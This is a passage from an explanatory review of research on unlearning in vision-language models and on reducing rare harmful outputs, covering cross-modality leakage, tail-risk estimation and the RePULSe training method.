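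The full method reduced this to 1.0%, the best result on the newer model's face task. Changing the encoder alone did not achieve this; Jia and colleagues also trained the language side on examples in which the model said it could not identify the person. The method also needs hand-made lists of synonyms and broader terms for each new task, and the researchers did not repeat their training runs to measure how much the results vary.

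### Knowledge spread across the model

Other work on VLMs suggests that the information a model must forget is not all stored in one part of the model. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. One method updated only important parameters, on the language side, the vision side or both. Updating both sides did not consistently work better than updating one, and the study concludes that knowledge of a person's identity is spread across the model.

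A model can also unlearn a fact through one kind of input and still reveal it through another. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that when a model had learned facts from images, unlearning them through written descriptions hardly affected its answers about the images. *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning* (2026) found that text-only training of the backbone did not guarantee forgetting in the complete VLM. *CAUSE* (2026) reports that gradient ascent and NPO on questions with images had a limited effect on text-only questions about the same facts. The two kinds of question produced different vectors inside the model, and unlearning changed those vectors by different amounts.

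A fact can disappear from the final answer but remain in the reasoning before it. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measured this in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A leakage score for facts in the model's reasoning was 78.5% before unlearning and still between 60.9% and 71.5% afterward, depending on which of six methods was used. The reduction was also not very selective. Gradient ascent lowered the score by 10.3 points for facts to forget and by 15.8 points for facts to keep.

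For text models, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) proposes training a small decoder at each layer to write out the forgotten answer from the model's internal vectors. According to the paper, multiple-choice tests can miss remaining knowledge because a model can fail them after a change to the ranking of just a few tokens. A decoder could learn some answers from its own training, so this kind of test needs a comparison with a model that was never trained on them.

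### Responses too rare to appear in training

Even when the aim is just to make bad responses rare, training acts directly on those that someone has collected or the model has produced. Other bad responses become less likely only if the effect carries over to them. Even rare responses matter at scale, because a response with a probability of one in a million would appear about 1,000 times in a billion answers.

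Ordinary tests are also likely to miss such responses. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000, a test with 500 samples has about a 5% chance of finding it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows how to estimate probabilities of this size from 500 samples. The method draws answers from an altered, less safe version of the model and corrects for the difference between the two versions. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) studied rare outputs that consume excessive computing resources and found that the estimates varied greatly between models and sets of prompts. A low rate on one set of prompts may therefore not hold for another.

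Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. The model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training lowers the probability of those with poor scores. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad answers to learn from. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with a method called RePULSe, which trains a second model, the proposal, to find bad answers. Each round has five steps:

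1. The proposal, which can start as a copy of the main model, writes several answers to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores them. Each answer y receives a weight proportional to p(y) · e^(−βr(y)) / q(y), where p(y) and q(y) are its probabilities under the main model and the proposal, r(y) is its reward, and β controls the emphasis on low rewards.
3. An update moves the proposal towards answers that have low rewards but are still relatively likely under the main model.
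4. The main model writes its own answers, and the reward model scores those too.
5. An update to the main model combines ordinary reinforcement learning on its own answers with gradient ascent on the weighted answers from the proposal.

The proposal's target is a distribution proportional to p(y) · e^(−βr(y)). Suppose the main model gives a polite answer with probability 0.999 and reward 5, and an insult with probability 0.001 and reward −5. If β is 1, a proposal that matched the target would produce the insult about 96% of the time, compared with once in 1,000 attempts for the main model. Because the target depends on the main model's current probabilities, the search can shift to other bad answers as training suppresses the first ones.

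Zhao and colleagues chose gradient ascent because the unlikelihood loss has little effect on improbable tokens, though they did not compare the two methods. The reinforcement learning part of the loss is meant to preserve good answers, and in the larger experiments it includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

### The trade-off with average reward

In a small test, DistilGPT2 completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which made it possible to calculate the total probability of a list of bad words, mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly at first, then barely at all. RePULSe kept lowering it and reached a much lower probability, with nearly the same average reward.

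Larger tests used text-only models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on 20,000 prompts. An answer counted as bad if its reward score was very low. Here, reducing bad answers usually lowered the average return somewhat, where return is the reward minus the penalty for moving away from the original model. At low rates of bad answers, RePULSe kept a higher average return than ordinary reinforcement learning and versions that penalised low rewards more heavily. It also did better than a version that used the main model as its own proposal, which supports training a separate proposal model.

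The comparison accounted for RePULSe's extra computation by having every method generate the same number of answers. RePULSe therefore made only half as many updates to the main model, which was enough because the models were close to the end of their useful training. When the penalty for moving away from the original model was weaker and training needed longer, the ordinary methods did better with their extra updates.

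The larger tests also could not measure failures as rare as one in a million, because they used 50,000 answers from each trained copy of the smaller model and 10,000 from each copy of the larger one. The method may be harder to apply to a model that is already well trained, because the proposal will have few bad answers to learn from at first. The method also relies on the reward model to identify bad answers, so it would not penalise a false description of an image that the reward model scored highly.
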